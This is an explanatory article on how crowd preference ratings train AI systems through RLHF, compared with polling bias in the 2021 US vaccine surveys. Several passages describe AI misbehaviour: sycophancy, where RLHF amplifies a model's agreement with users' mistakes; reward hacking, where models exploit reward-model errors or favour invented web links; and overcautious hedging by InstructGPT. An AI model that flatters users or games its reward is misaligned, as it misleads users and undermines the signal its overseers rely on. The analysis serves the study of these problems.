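# Polling large numbers of people to train AI systems, and the biases of the results

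## How a poll becomes a training signal

Many AI systems learn from what large numbers of people say they like. Developers show people items (a chatbot's answers, short videos, statements, moral dilemmas), collect their judgments, and use them to steer what a system produces or displays. This is called preference learning, and it means fitting a model to people's ratings or comparisons so that it predicts which items they will prefer. Much of the work resembles opinion polling, but instead of publishing the result, a developer turns it into a score and trains a system to raise that score.

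First, the developer asks people, called raters, to judge some items, and combines their judgments into scores. The developer then uses these scores to train a reward model, which learns to score items that nobody has judged. Finally, the developer trains another system to produce items that the reward model scores highly. When that system is a language model, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

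### Ratings, comparisons and buttons

A rating is a judgment of one item on a scale, such as 6 out of 7 for a chatbot's answer. A 6 means that the rater thought the answer was good, not just better than another answer. But raters may use the scale differently, so two people who think an answer is equally good may give it a 6 and a 4.

Having raters compare two items and choose the better one avoids this problem because there is no scale to interpret. But a comparison doesn't measure how good either item is. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book-length introduction to the method, that the winning answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be wrong. Developers still mostly train on comparisons, which they either collect directly or extract from a rater's ranking of several answers.

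Button presses are the cheapest feedback to collect. A user gives an answer a thumbs up, or picks one of several images that a generator offers. These users had a real purpose in asking, which paid raters usually lack. But a thumbs up doesn't include a reason or a comparison with another answer, and the opinions of users who press nothing go unrecorded. The results are therefore subject to self-selection, which means that people decide whether to answer, so those who do may differ from those who don't.

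Some interfaces also ask how strongly a rater prefers one answer, but developers have tended to discard that information. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic's early interface recorded the strength of each preference. The team dropped comparisons at the weakest setting and weighted the rest equally, so among those it kept, a narrow preference counted as much as an emphatic one.

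### From votes to scores

An aggregation rule is the method by which many people's judgments become one score or ranking. There are several (the Borda count, for one, ranks each item by how often people prefer it to the other items on offer), but RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a score r and links the scores to votes like this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

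Suppose 75% of raters prefer A. The odds are then three to one, and solving the formula for the gap between the scores gives rA − rB = ln 3, or about 1.10. Other shares work the same way:

| Share preferring A | Odds | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 55% | 11 to 9 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |

The calculation does not account for how much people care. If 75 people find A very slightly nicer and 25 find it insulting, the gap is 1.10, and it is still 1.10 if the 75 are passionate and the 25 nearly indifferent. A divided public of 75 firm supporters and 25 firm opponents also produces the same gap as an undecided public of 100 people who would each choose A three times out of four.

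The model also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the two gaps add up to 2.20, so the model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time. People's actual choices may not match this prediction, particularly when different groups have different reasons for choosing.

### The reward model and the training run

Early chatbot developers collected far fewer judgments per pair than the worked example assumes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team dropped ties and, to save money, had most comparisons judged by a single contractor. The resulting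 data cover roughly 33,000 prompts but contain few pairs with enough judgments to calculate a share such as 75%, so the reward model has to estimate from similar pairs how a crowd would have split.

The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. During training it scores both answers in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the scores into the probability that the rater would choose the answer she did. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the chosen answer scored 1.10 higher, the probability is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.29; if it scored 1.10 lower, the probability is 0.25 and the penalty is 1.39. If raters choose one kind of answer three times in four across many similar pairs, the average penalty is lowest when that kind scores ln 3 (about 1.10) higher. A single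 calculation therefore combines the votes and trains the model to predict them.

To test how well reward models predict people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better. Bai and colleagues checked whether score gaps matched the frequencies that the formula implies. The match was very close for a model trained on judgments of helpfulness, at least for answers resembling those in the training data.

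The last step needs no raters. OpenAI's team had the language model answer about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The team also added a penalty that grew as the language model drifted from its starting point, to limit how much training exploited the reward model's mistakes.

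The method worked very well by the contractors' own standards. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time.

### The first rater pools

Only a small number of people rated answers for these early systems. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It screened candidates partly on whether they agreed with the researchers about which text was sensitive and which answers were better, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement, so the pool leaned towards the researchers' judgment before the work began. Over 96% of the data was in English. Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters of them were under 35, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Each 22% is only about four people, and roughly half the team did not reply, so these figures may not describe the whole team accurately.

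Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the contractors, to themselves as writers of the instructions, and to the customers whose prompts they used. Many of those customers came off a waitlist that had begun with OpenAI employees. A second set of contractors, who had produced no training data and passed no screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. This is decent evidence that the model hadn't just picked up forty people's quirks, but weaker evidence about the wider public, since both sets came from the same two vendors.

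Anthropic relied mainly on an even smaller group. In the early phase, about 20 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, supplied some 80% of the comparisons. The company later gave most of its priority work to around 30 "select" workers, based largely in the United States, whom it chose by spot-checking their writing. Of the 28 who answered a demographic survey, 19 were white and none was over 54. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, hoping that variety would make up for the lack of checking. Researchers and workers agreed on about 63% of a sample of comparisons, a rate the team called poor. This process produced some 160,000 comparisons.

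A few dozen contractors could not represent everyone who would use these models or be affected by them, so developers looked for a broader range of people among their own users, on public voting sites and in many more countries.

Today's models are hard to compare with those in the two 2022 papers. According to Lambert, professional workforces still produce the preference data for the most popular language models, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the feedback now comes from other AI models. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released its human preference data in full along with its collection methods. The 2022 papers are old, but they are unusually informative about their raters.

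### Where error enters

Survey researchers have spent decades cataloguing how polls go wrong, and Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that the same problems affect training data. They call a human judgment used in training a label. A labelling screen looks like a web survey, and RLHF in particular collects opinions, which are the hardest thing to survey. *Position* acknowledges that the aims differ. A survey estimates what share of a population would give each answer, whereas a developer wants patterns that predict judgments of new items. So no single item needs a representative panel, but the data set as a whole should include the population's views. Surveys and training both need accurate answers from the right people, but in training the rule that combines the answers is a further source of error.

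Bias arises when people's willingness to take part is correlated with their tendency to give a particular label. Eckman and colleagues imagine a cyclist who is fed up with cars in the bike lane. She is more likely than most people to volunteer to label photographs of possible violations, and more likely to see a violation in a doubtful one. Hiring more people like her does not help, because a larger sample recruited the same way has the same bias. The evidence that raters' backgrounds affect their labels is fairly solid for judgments of offensive language. Eckman and colleagues cite studies in which conservative raters flagged anti-Black language less often, and others in which models trained on different groups' labels made different predictions.

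Pollsters weight answers, counting some more than others so that the respondents match the target population on known traits. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers, notes that machine learning researchers typically make no such correction. One practical reason is that with about three raters per item and thousands of items, no single item can have a representative panel. Weighting also works only if the developer has recorded the traits that matter, and many data sets include no information about their raters.

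Error also depends on what people are asked. In the standard account, a respondent has to understand the question, search her memory, form a judgment and fit it to the options given, and people take shortcuts at every stage. Some give an opinion when they have none, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. The two companies' raters also faced different questions. Anthropic's workers judged answers to their own messages, so they knew what they had wanted, while OpenAI's contractors judged answers to strangers' prompts and had to guess what the strangers wanted.

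Instructions to raters can affect how the finished model behaves. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT hedged too much. For example, when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that too many factors were involved to predict the outcome. They suspected the cause was their instruction to contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts. Raters can also fail to check what they cannot easily see. Anthropic told its workers not to reward false statements, but they often preferred answers containing broken web links.

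Combining raters' judgments can distort the result even if the raters are perfectly representative and careful. Under Bradley–Terry, an answer that mildly pleases three quarters of people and badly hurts the rest scores 1.10 higher than the alternative. Ouyang and colleagues saw this problem and suggested that, for text affecting a minority group, the judgments of raters from that group might deserve more weight. More data can't settle how to set those weights, because that is a decision about whose opinion counts.

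### Why training magnifies a bias

If a poll overstates support for A by five points, a reader who knows about the error can allow for it. Training can magnify such an error because the system searches for whatever scores highest. In the simplest form of this search, best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains an impressive but invented web link, and the reward model overrates such links so much that an answer with one always scores higher than one without. With 16 answers per prompt, the number Anthropic most often used when it collected data this way, about 15% of users would see an invented link. With 100 answers, 63% would.

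Full RLHF training shifts the model more smoothly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies the tendency of AI systems to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. It starts from the exact solution of an idealised training run, in which the trained model produces each answer with its original probability multiplied by exp(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The answer's score is r, and β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring answers.

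If a model endorses a user's mistake half the time and corrects it half the time, and 55% of raters prefer the endorsement, the score gap is 0.20. At β = 1, the trained model endorses the mistake 55% of the time, which matches the poll. The rate rises to 73% at β = 5, 88% at β = 10, and 98% at β = 20. InstructGPT's drift penalty corresponds to a β of 50, although a real training run only approximates these idealized results.

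The same arithmetic would amplify a good tendency. If 55% of raters preferred the correction, a model trained at β = 10 would produce corrections 88% of the time, and much of RLHF's success presumably comes from small, helpful preferences like this. The effect is also weaker if the model rarely made the mistake before training.

Some faults in a reward model come from noise rather than from biases that raters share, and developers can test for noise. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against one reward model while scoring its responses with both. The two sets of scores stayed close for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model had begun to exploit errors specific to that reward model.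 But the same workers had supplied both halves of the data, so a shared preference for fake links would have appeared in both, and the test would have missed it.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model in place of human raters so they could compare the score a system was optimized for with the score it was supposed to earn. As the system moved further from its starting point, the score it was supposed to earn rose at first, roughly with the square root of the distance, and then fell.

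More data postpones the fall, but it takes a lot more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons and found that the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million improves the gain by only about 40%. Their case is also favourable, because the simulated raters make random errors at most and share no bias. When real raters share a bias, more comparisons from them only reinforce that bias in the reward model.

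## Why a very large survey can still be wrong: the 2021 US vaccine surveys

Collecting more answers doesn't remove bias from an ordinary poll either, and pollsters can rarely tell how far off they are, because the true figure is usually unknown. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled state and local counts of first doses while several surveys were asking adults whether they had had a dose. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these surveys with the official count from January to May 2021.

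### Three surveys and an official count

Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, ran the largest survey with Facebook. *Leveraging 13 million responses to the U.S. COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey* describes how Facebook picked a random sample of its adult users every day and put an advertisement for the survey in their news feeds. Anyone who clicked went to a questionnaire that the university administered. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey contacted people by text message and email, so it could reach only the roughly 81% of households whose contact details the bureau had. The smallest of the three, by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos, used a standing panel. Ipsos had recruited the panel by post from a random sample of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

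The paper's preprint, *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), also reports how many of the people invited to each survey took part.

| | Delphi–Facebook | Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 250,000 a week | 75,000 every two weeks | 1,000 a wave |
| Invited people who took part | 1% | 6–8% | 50% |
| Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4 points |

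The CDC's figures also had errors, since some states reported doses late. But even if the official count was 5% too high or too low, Delphi–Facebook overstated uptake by at least 14 percentage points.

Delphi–Facebook's margins of error made its estimates more misleading. Its intervals were too narrow to see on the paper's graph, and they missed the official figure. The Axios–Ipsos survey's 95% confidence interval contained that figure in 10 of 11 waves. A standard margin of error covers only the chance error in a random sample. It shrinks as the number of responses grows, even if the respondents don't represent the population.

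Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure, so small size does not explain why Axios–Ipsos was accurate.

### An exact formula for the error

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) used a few lines of algebra to show how a sample's size and bias combine.

Each person in a population of N people has two numbers, X and R. X is what the survey is meant to measure, and is 1 if the person has had a vaccine dose (or likes a product) and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if the person's answer ends up in the data and 0 otherwise. The average of R over the whole population is f, the share of people who answer.

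The survey's estimate is the average of X among those who answered. Since R × X is zero for everyone else, this equals the average of R × X over the whole population, divided by f. Subtracting the true figure gives

error = average(RX) / f − average(X) = [average(RX) − f × average(X)] / f

The part in square brackets is the covariance of R and X, which is positive when people with a high X are more likely to answer. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so it equals ρ × σR × σ, where ρ is the correlation between answering and X, and σ is the standard deviation of X. Because R is always 0 or 1, σR is √(f(1−f)). Dividing by f leaves

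error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

The last factor, σ, measures how much people differ. If everyone agreed, σ would be zero and a single answer would be enough. The middle factor depends only on the share of the population that answers and falls as that share grows, so 10,000 answers make it much smaller in a small town than in a country. The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between whether a person answers and what the survey measures. The formula holds however the sample was chosen, provided that people answer truthfully.

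Even in a random sample, chance makes ρ differ from zero, typically by about 1/√N. When f is small, the middle factor is close to √(N/n), where n is the number of answers. Multiplying these two factors by σ cancels N and gives a typical error of σ/√n, the textbook formula. Pollsters can therefore normally ignore the size of the population. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, ρ doesn't necessarily shrink as the population grows, so N no longer cancels.

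### What 10,000 answers can be worth

Suppose a company asks all of its million users whether they like its product, and half of them do. Of the users who like it, 1.5% respond, compared with 0.5% of those who don't like it. The company gets 7,500 favourable answers and 2,500 unfavourable ones, so it estimates approval at 75%, with a margin of error of less than one point, when the true figure is 50%.

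Here f is 0.01, so the middle factor is √99, or about 9.95. With opinion split evenly, σ is 0.5. The error is 0.25, so ρ is 0.25 / (9.95 × 0.5), or about 0.05. In most research a correlation of 0.05 would look negligible.

The effective sample size is the size of a random sample whose typical error would be this large. A random sample of m users has a typical error of 0.5/√m, which equals 0.25 when m = 4. The company therefore learns about as much about average opinion from the 10,000 answers as it would from asking four users picked at random.

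Collecting more answers in the same way wouldn't help. If everyone who likes the product answered, and a third of those who don't, the company would have about 667,000 answers from its million users and would still find 75% approval. A bigger company would do no better. With 100 million users and the original response rates, it would get a million answers, which would still be only as accurate as a random sample of four people. In *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Valerie Bradley discusses why people mistakenly expect more data to help. A sample of 99% of the population can't be far wrong even if it is somewhat biased, so people expect estimates to get steadily better as a data set grows towards that size, but in practice few large data sets come close to it.

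Much smaller correlations can also make a large survey inaccurate. Meng estimated from a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election that ρ for supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005, meaning that his supporters were slightly underrepresented. He then supposed that all the campaign's polls together had reached 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters. With that ρ, the combined polls would show Trump at 47.5% in a tied race. A random sample of 400 people would typically be off by the same 2.5 points.

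Yang, Dempsey and colleagues applied the formula to the Facebook survey's weekly estimates from February to May 2021 (*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, 2024). The median ρ was 0.0079, the middle factor about 33 and σ about 0.49. Multiplying these gives an error of 13 percentage points, about what a random sample of 15 people would produce. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April, the survey's 250,000 weekly answers were about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

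Ordinary differences in who responds could explain the survey's error. In Yang and colleagues' data, the survey's estimate reached 77% in mid-May, when the official figure was 62%. If self-selection caused the whole gap, vaccinated adults needed to be only about twice as likely as unvaccinated ones to end up in the weighted sample.

### Why weighting did not repair the large surveys

All three surveys weighted their answers. Whether weighting works depends on why some people answer more readily than others. In the company example, suppose half the users are young and half are older, and that 80% of the young users like the product but only 20% of the older ones do. Overall approval is still 50%.

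If 1.5% of young users and 0.5% of older users answer, regardless of what they think of the product, the raw result is 65% approval. Counting each older user's answer three times brings it back to exactly 50%. Within each age group, the users who answered have the same opinions as those who didn't, so the sample's only flaw was its mix of ages.

Suppose, as before, that people who like the product answer 1.5% of the time and people who don't answer 0.5% of the time, whatever their age. Then 92% of the answers from young users are favourable, and 43% of the answers from older users are. Weighting the two groups equally gives 68%.

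| Who answers more readily | Raw result | Weighted by age | True approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young users, whatever their opinion | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| Users who like the product, whatever their age | 75% | 68% | 50% |

After weighting, both samples match the user base exactly on age, and the company could not tell from the second sample that its result is 18 points too high. Weighting removes the bias only if, among people with the same recorded traits, those with different opinions are equally likely to answer. The same condition applies to methods that reweight training labels, such as PAIR, which repeats labels from underrepresented groups.

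The Facebook survey's weights adjusted for age, gender and some attributes that Facebook did not specify, but not for education or race. In late March, 21% of its weighted sample had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of American adults. People with less education were less likely to have had a dose, so having too few of them in the weighted sample pushed the estimate up. Based on the vaccination rates that Household Pulse found at each level of education, this accounts for only about three of the 11 points by which the survey was too high at the time.

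Household Pulse did weight on education and race. Only 14% of its raw sample had no education beyond high school, and weighting raised this to the correct 39%. The survey still overstated vaccine uptake by 14 percentage points in May. Presumably the less educated people who replied to a message from the Census Bureau were more likely to be vaccinated than those who ignored it. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and living in a rural area contributed to the error, since both are linked to vaccination. Neither large survey asked about partisanship, so neither could weight on it.

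To separate the effects of weighting and recruitment, Bradley and colleagues reweighted a March wave of Axios–Ipsos data using only age and gender, as a stand-in for Facebook's method. The estimate rose from 36% to 37%. The official figure was 35% and Delphi–Facebook's was 46%, so the cruder weights account for about one point of the ten-point gap between the two surveys. Most of the rest probably came from differences in who answered. Even dropping just 21 panel members without home internet raised the Axios–Ipsos estimate by half a point.

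Weighting can also increase the error. Meng shows that with unequal weights the middle factor of the formula becomes √((1−f+CV²)/f), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. This factor grows as the weights become more uneven, so weighting reduces the error only if the reduction in ρ more than offsets that growth.

Even a carefully recruited survey can be wrong. Yang and colleagues studied a telephone survey in India by the polling organisation CVoter, which used random sampling and interviewed about 2,700 people a week. About 55% of the people it contacted responded, and its weighted sample closely matched the census on age, gender, education and urban or rural residence. It still overstated vaccine uptake by an average of 14 percentage points. Facebook's Indian survey, with about 25,000 responses a week, overstated uptake by an average of 37 points. Its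 weekly estimates were typically about as accurate as those from a random sample of two people.

### Finding ρ without an official count

A data set includes only people who answered, so it can't show on its own how answering is related to opinion. Calculating that correlation, ρ, requires the true figure from another source. StatsChat's *Making it up in volume* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, notes that such figures are rare. Elections come closest, but they give the true figure for only one point in time. Nobody keeps an official count of how many users were satisfied with a chatbot's answer, so the size of the bias is unknown for ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings and for votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots.

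A ρ calculated from an outside figure reflects more than self-selection. If some unvaccinated people claimed to have had a dose, their false answers would raise the estimate, and ρ would include that increase.

Pollsters who have an official count can weight their sample to match it. The AP–NORC poll began doing this with the CDC's figures in June 2021, so its error on vaccine uptake was zero by design. The correction may also help with closely related questions, such as willingness to be vaccinated, but ρ can differ from question to question.

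The team behind the Facebook survey objected to judging it by the formula. Replying to an earlier version of the Bradley paper in *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) argued that the survey performed well for its intended goals, and that the formula applied only to estimates of a population average. Delphi had advised users to rely on the survey mainly for comparisons between places, groups and dates. This defence is reasonable in principle, because if two estimates are too high by the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes the error. Bradley and colleagues answered that Delphi had itself published estimates of the overall level. They also found that the survey overstated how fast uptake was rising, and that its ranking of the states agreed poorly with the official one in March, though much better by May.

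Yang and colleagues' results partly support both sides. For the change in uptake from one week to the next, the Facebook survey was typically as accurate as a random sample of about 10,000 people, compared with 15 for the level in any one week. For the gap between women and men, it was as accurate as a random sample of about 2,000, compared with 7 for the overall level. So most of the bias canceled out, but not all of it. The survey put the gap at about 5 points when it was really 7. Small weekly errors also added up, so over the period studied the survey's figure rose by 56 points while the official figure rose by 46.

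Cancellation could matter a great deal to a developer who only wants to know which of two answers users prefer. Suppose answer A satisfies 60% of users, answer B satisfies 50%, and satisfied users are three times as likely as dissatisfied ones to press a rating button. The recorded approval rates are then 82% for A and 75% for B. Both are far too high, but A still comes out ahead. The bias adds the same amount to both answers' log odds, the scale that Bradley–Terry scores use, so the gap between them on that scale is correct.

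But suppose B contains a good joke, and the users who enjoy it are five times as likely to press a button as those who don't. B's recorded approval rises to 83%, and it overtakes A even though it satisfies fewer people. The bias cancels only when both items prompt people to respond to the same degree, and a developer who sees only the button presses can't check whether this is so.

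## How question wording and order change the labels: annotation experiments

Even a perfectly representative group of raters would give different labels if a developer asked the question differently. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording, order or format of a question whose substance stays the same. In a classic survey example, people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette ads on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Answers to questions about opinions are more prone to these effects than answers to questions about facts.

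### Five versions of one labelling task

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether these effects carry over into training data and the models trained on it. The models were small text classifiers rather than chatbots.

The team recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, to label 3,000 English-language tweets. Every rater read the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language. The team then randomly assigned each rater to one of five versions of the task, which differed only in layout and order. Three raters labelled each tweet in each version, and each rater labelled up to 50 tweets.

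| Version of the task | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

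Raters who checked all their tweets for hate speech before considering the other label found a quarter more of it than raters who saw both labels on one screen. The one-screen layout produced the fewest labels of both kinds, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. Raters using it may have ticked the first box that seemed right and moved on, or seeing both labels together may have made them think more about the difference between the two. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the hate speech button always came first.

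Fatigue may also have contributed. Raters who went through their tweets twice used the second label less often than raters who had started with that label.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Kern and colleagues also summarise a 2022 experiment by some of the same researchers, in which raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In the 2023 experiment, swapping the order of the two screens changed the figure by only 1.4 percentage points. Using one screen instead of two led raters to label more tweets as offensive in 2022 but fewer in 2023. Layout clearly changes the labels, but a developer could not have predicted from the first experiment which way to correct the second.

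The team then trained copies of BERT, a small language model widely used to classify text, on the labels from each version. They compared the models' predictions using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On offensive language, alpha was 0.86 to 0.90 among the four models trained on labels from separate questions, but only 0.68 to 0.75 between those models and the one trained on one-screen labels.

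That model was also the least accurate at detecting offensive language. Its success rates on offensive and inoffensive tweets averaged 77%, compared with 79–80% for the others. But four fifths of the test labels came from the other layouts, so the lower score partly reflects a different standard rather than a worse model. On hate speech, accuracy ranged from 68% to 70%, and models did no better on test labels collected with the same layout as their training labels. No layout was clearly best, and no true count of hateful tweets exists to settle which labels were right.

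### The effect of earlier items

Raters also judge an item partly against what they have just seen. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found clear signs of this in three crowdsourced data sets. A poor item may lower the next one's score, or raise it by contrast. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) also found that raters' judgments changed with the order of the items.

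One rater who worked on the data described in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that, after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores than they might have otherwise.

Each rater on that project saw the texts in a different random order. A text can still skew the judgment of the next one, but the distortion falls on different items for different raters and tends to average out. If everyone sees the same order, the same preceding text skews every rater's judgment of a given item, and adding raters doesn't reduce this bias.

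Preparing raters for the task can change their answers too. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 44 people who did an ordinary harm-rating task with 60 whose task added a step meant to draw on their lived experience. The average harm rating was 2.78 in the first group and 3.12 in the second. The difference appeared both in raters with relevant experience and in those without it. The evidence is only suggestive because the groups were small and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time.

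### Answers without settled opinions

A rater whose answer changes with the layout may not have had a firm opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether ratings reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on three ideas from research on surveys and decision-making.

People with no opinion may still answer a question, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called non-attitudes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were only weakly related, as if many had answered at random. A rater scoring a chatbot's reply to "Hello" is in a similar position, because they must give a score even though there is little to have an opinion about.

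Other preferences are real but constructed, meaning that people work them out when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic set out this view in 1995. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. The response format can matter too, since people sometimes choose A over B but rate B higher when scoring each separately. A model trained on their comparisons would learn to favour A, and one trained on their ratings would learn to favour B.

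Raters can also read the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Suppose a user says he has lost his job, and one answer lists the benefits he can claim while the other consoles him. Two raters could agree about which answer is more informative and which is kinder, but disagree about which is more helpful. If they disagree because they value different things, it may make sense to train different models for different users. If they just understood the question differently, the developer should write a clearer question.

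The effect of unreliable answers on training depends heavily on whether they are random or favor the same option. Suppose 60% of raters have a real preference, and three quarters of them prefer A. If the remaining 40% choose at random, A gets 65% of the votes. The Bradley–Terry gap between A and B shrinks from 1.10 to 0.62, but A still wins. If the remaining 40% all choose B because it appears first on the screen, A gets 45% and loses.

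### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Most preference data sets can't be used to detect unstable opinions, because the same person rarely judges the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched two data sets for cases where someone judged nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people scored chatbots' answers on a slider. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

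Software converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The team compared these lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. They counted two prompts as similar if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. If one person's scores for a similar pair differed by 15 points or more, the team called the pair inconsistent.

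By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

Both percentages include cases where different scores make sense. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers. In the other 71, the rater scored two different answers and may have liked one better. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In a robustness check of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, the rate was 54.9%. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain the difference, but PRISM's raters saw several answers to each prompt, so the larger set probably includes many pairs of different answers.

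The 673 pairs of scores in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. The team considered three of these prompt pairs equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to an animal. A careful rater should score those prompts differently, and by the team's coding, raters correctly did so in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases. The three equivalent pairs give a cleaner measure of inconsistency. Raters' two scores for these differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

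Even large changes in individual raters' scores can cancel out in the average. Raters scored two equivalent versions of a question about how to reverse-engineer an app. The first was framed as a question about security researchers, and the second came from someone studying penetration testing. Between the two versions, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48 and 49.

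Another pair of requests asked, in different technical terms, how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. A similar share of raters, 24%, changed their score by more than 30 points, and one went from 100 to 0. This time the averages also differed, at 80 and 65, and adding more raters wouldn't close that gap. But the gap is a wording effect only if the two requests are equivalent, which was one researcher's judgment. The version with the higher score mentioned ignoring alarms, which some raters may reasonably have found more dangerous.

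### What 44 repeated ratings can show

The team narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which one person had scored the same model's identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They read each case and assigned it a cause.

| Assigned cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
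| Mistake in using the task | 4 | An answer that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the cases can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because they could not think of a real preference anyone might have about them.

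The other seven non-attitudes involved factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, and none of those counted as a non-attitude. The cases give little evidence of the problem that most worries Ghafouri and colleagues, which is raters judging value-laden questions without a real opinion.

It is also unclear whether the repeated scores reflect opinions that changed over time. Converse's respondents answered months apart, whereas PRISM's raters took about 70 minutes on average to finish the whole task. Kirk and colleagues explain that after the first message in a conversation, raters scored two answers from the same model in each turn. Some of the "repeats" may therefore have been identical answers on the same screen.

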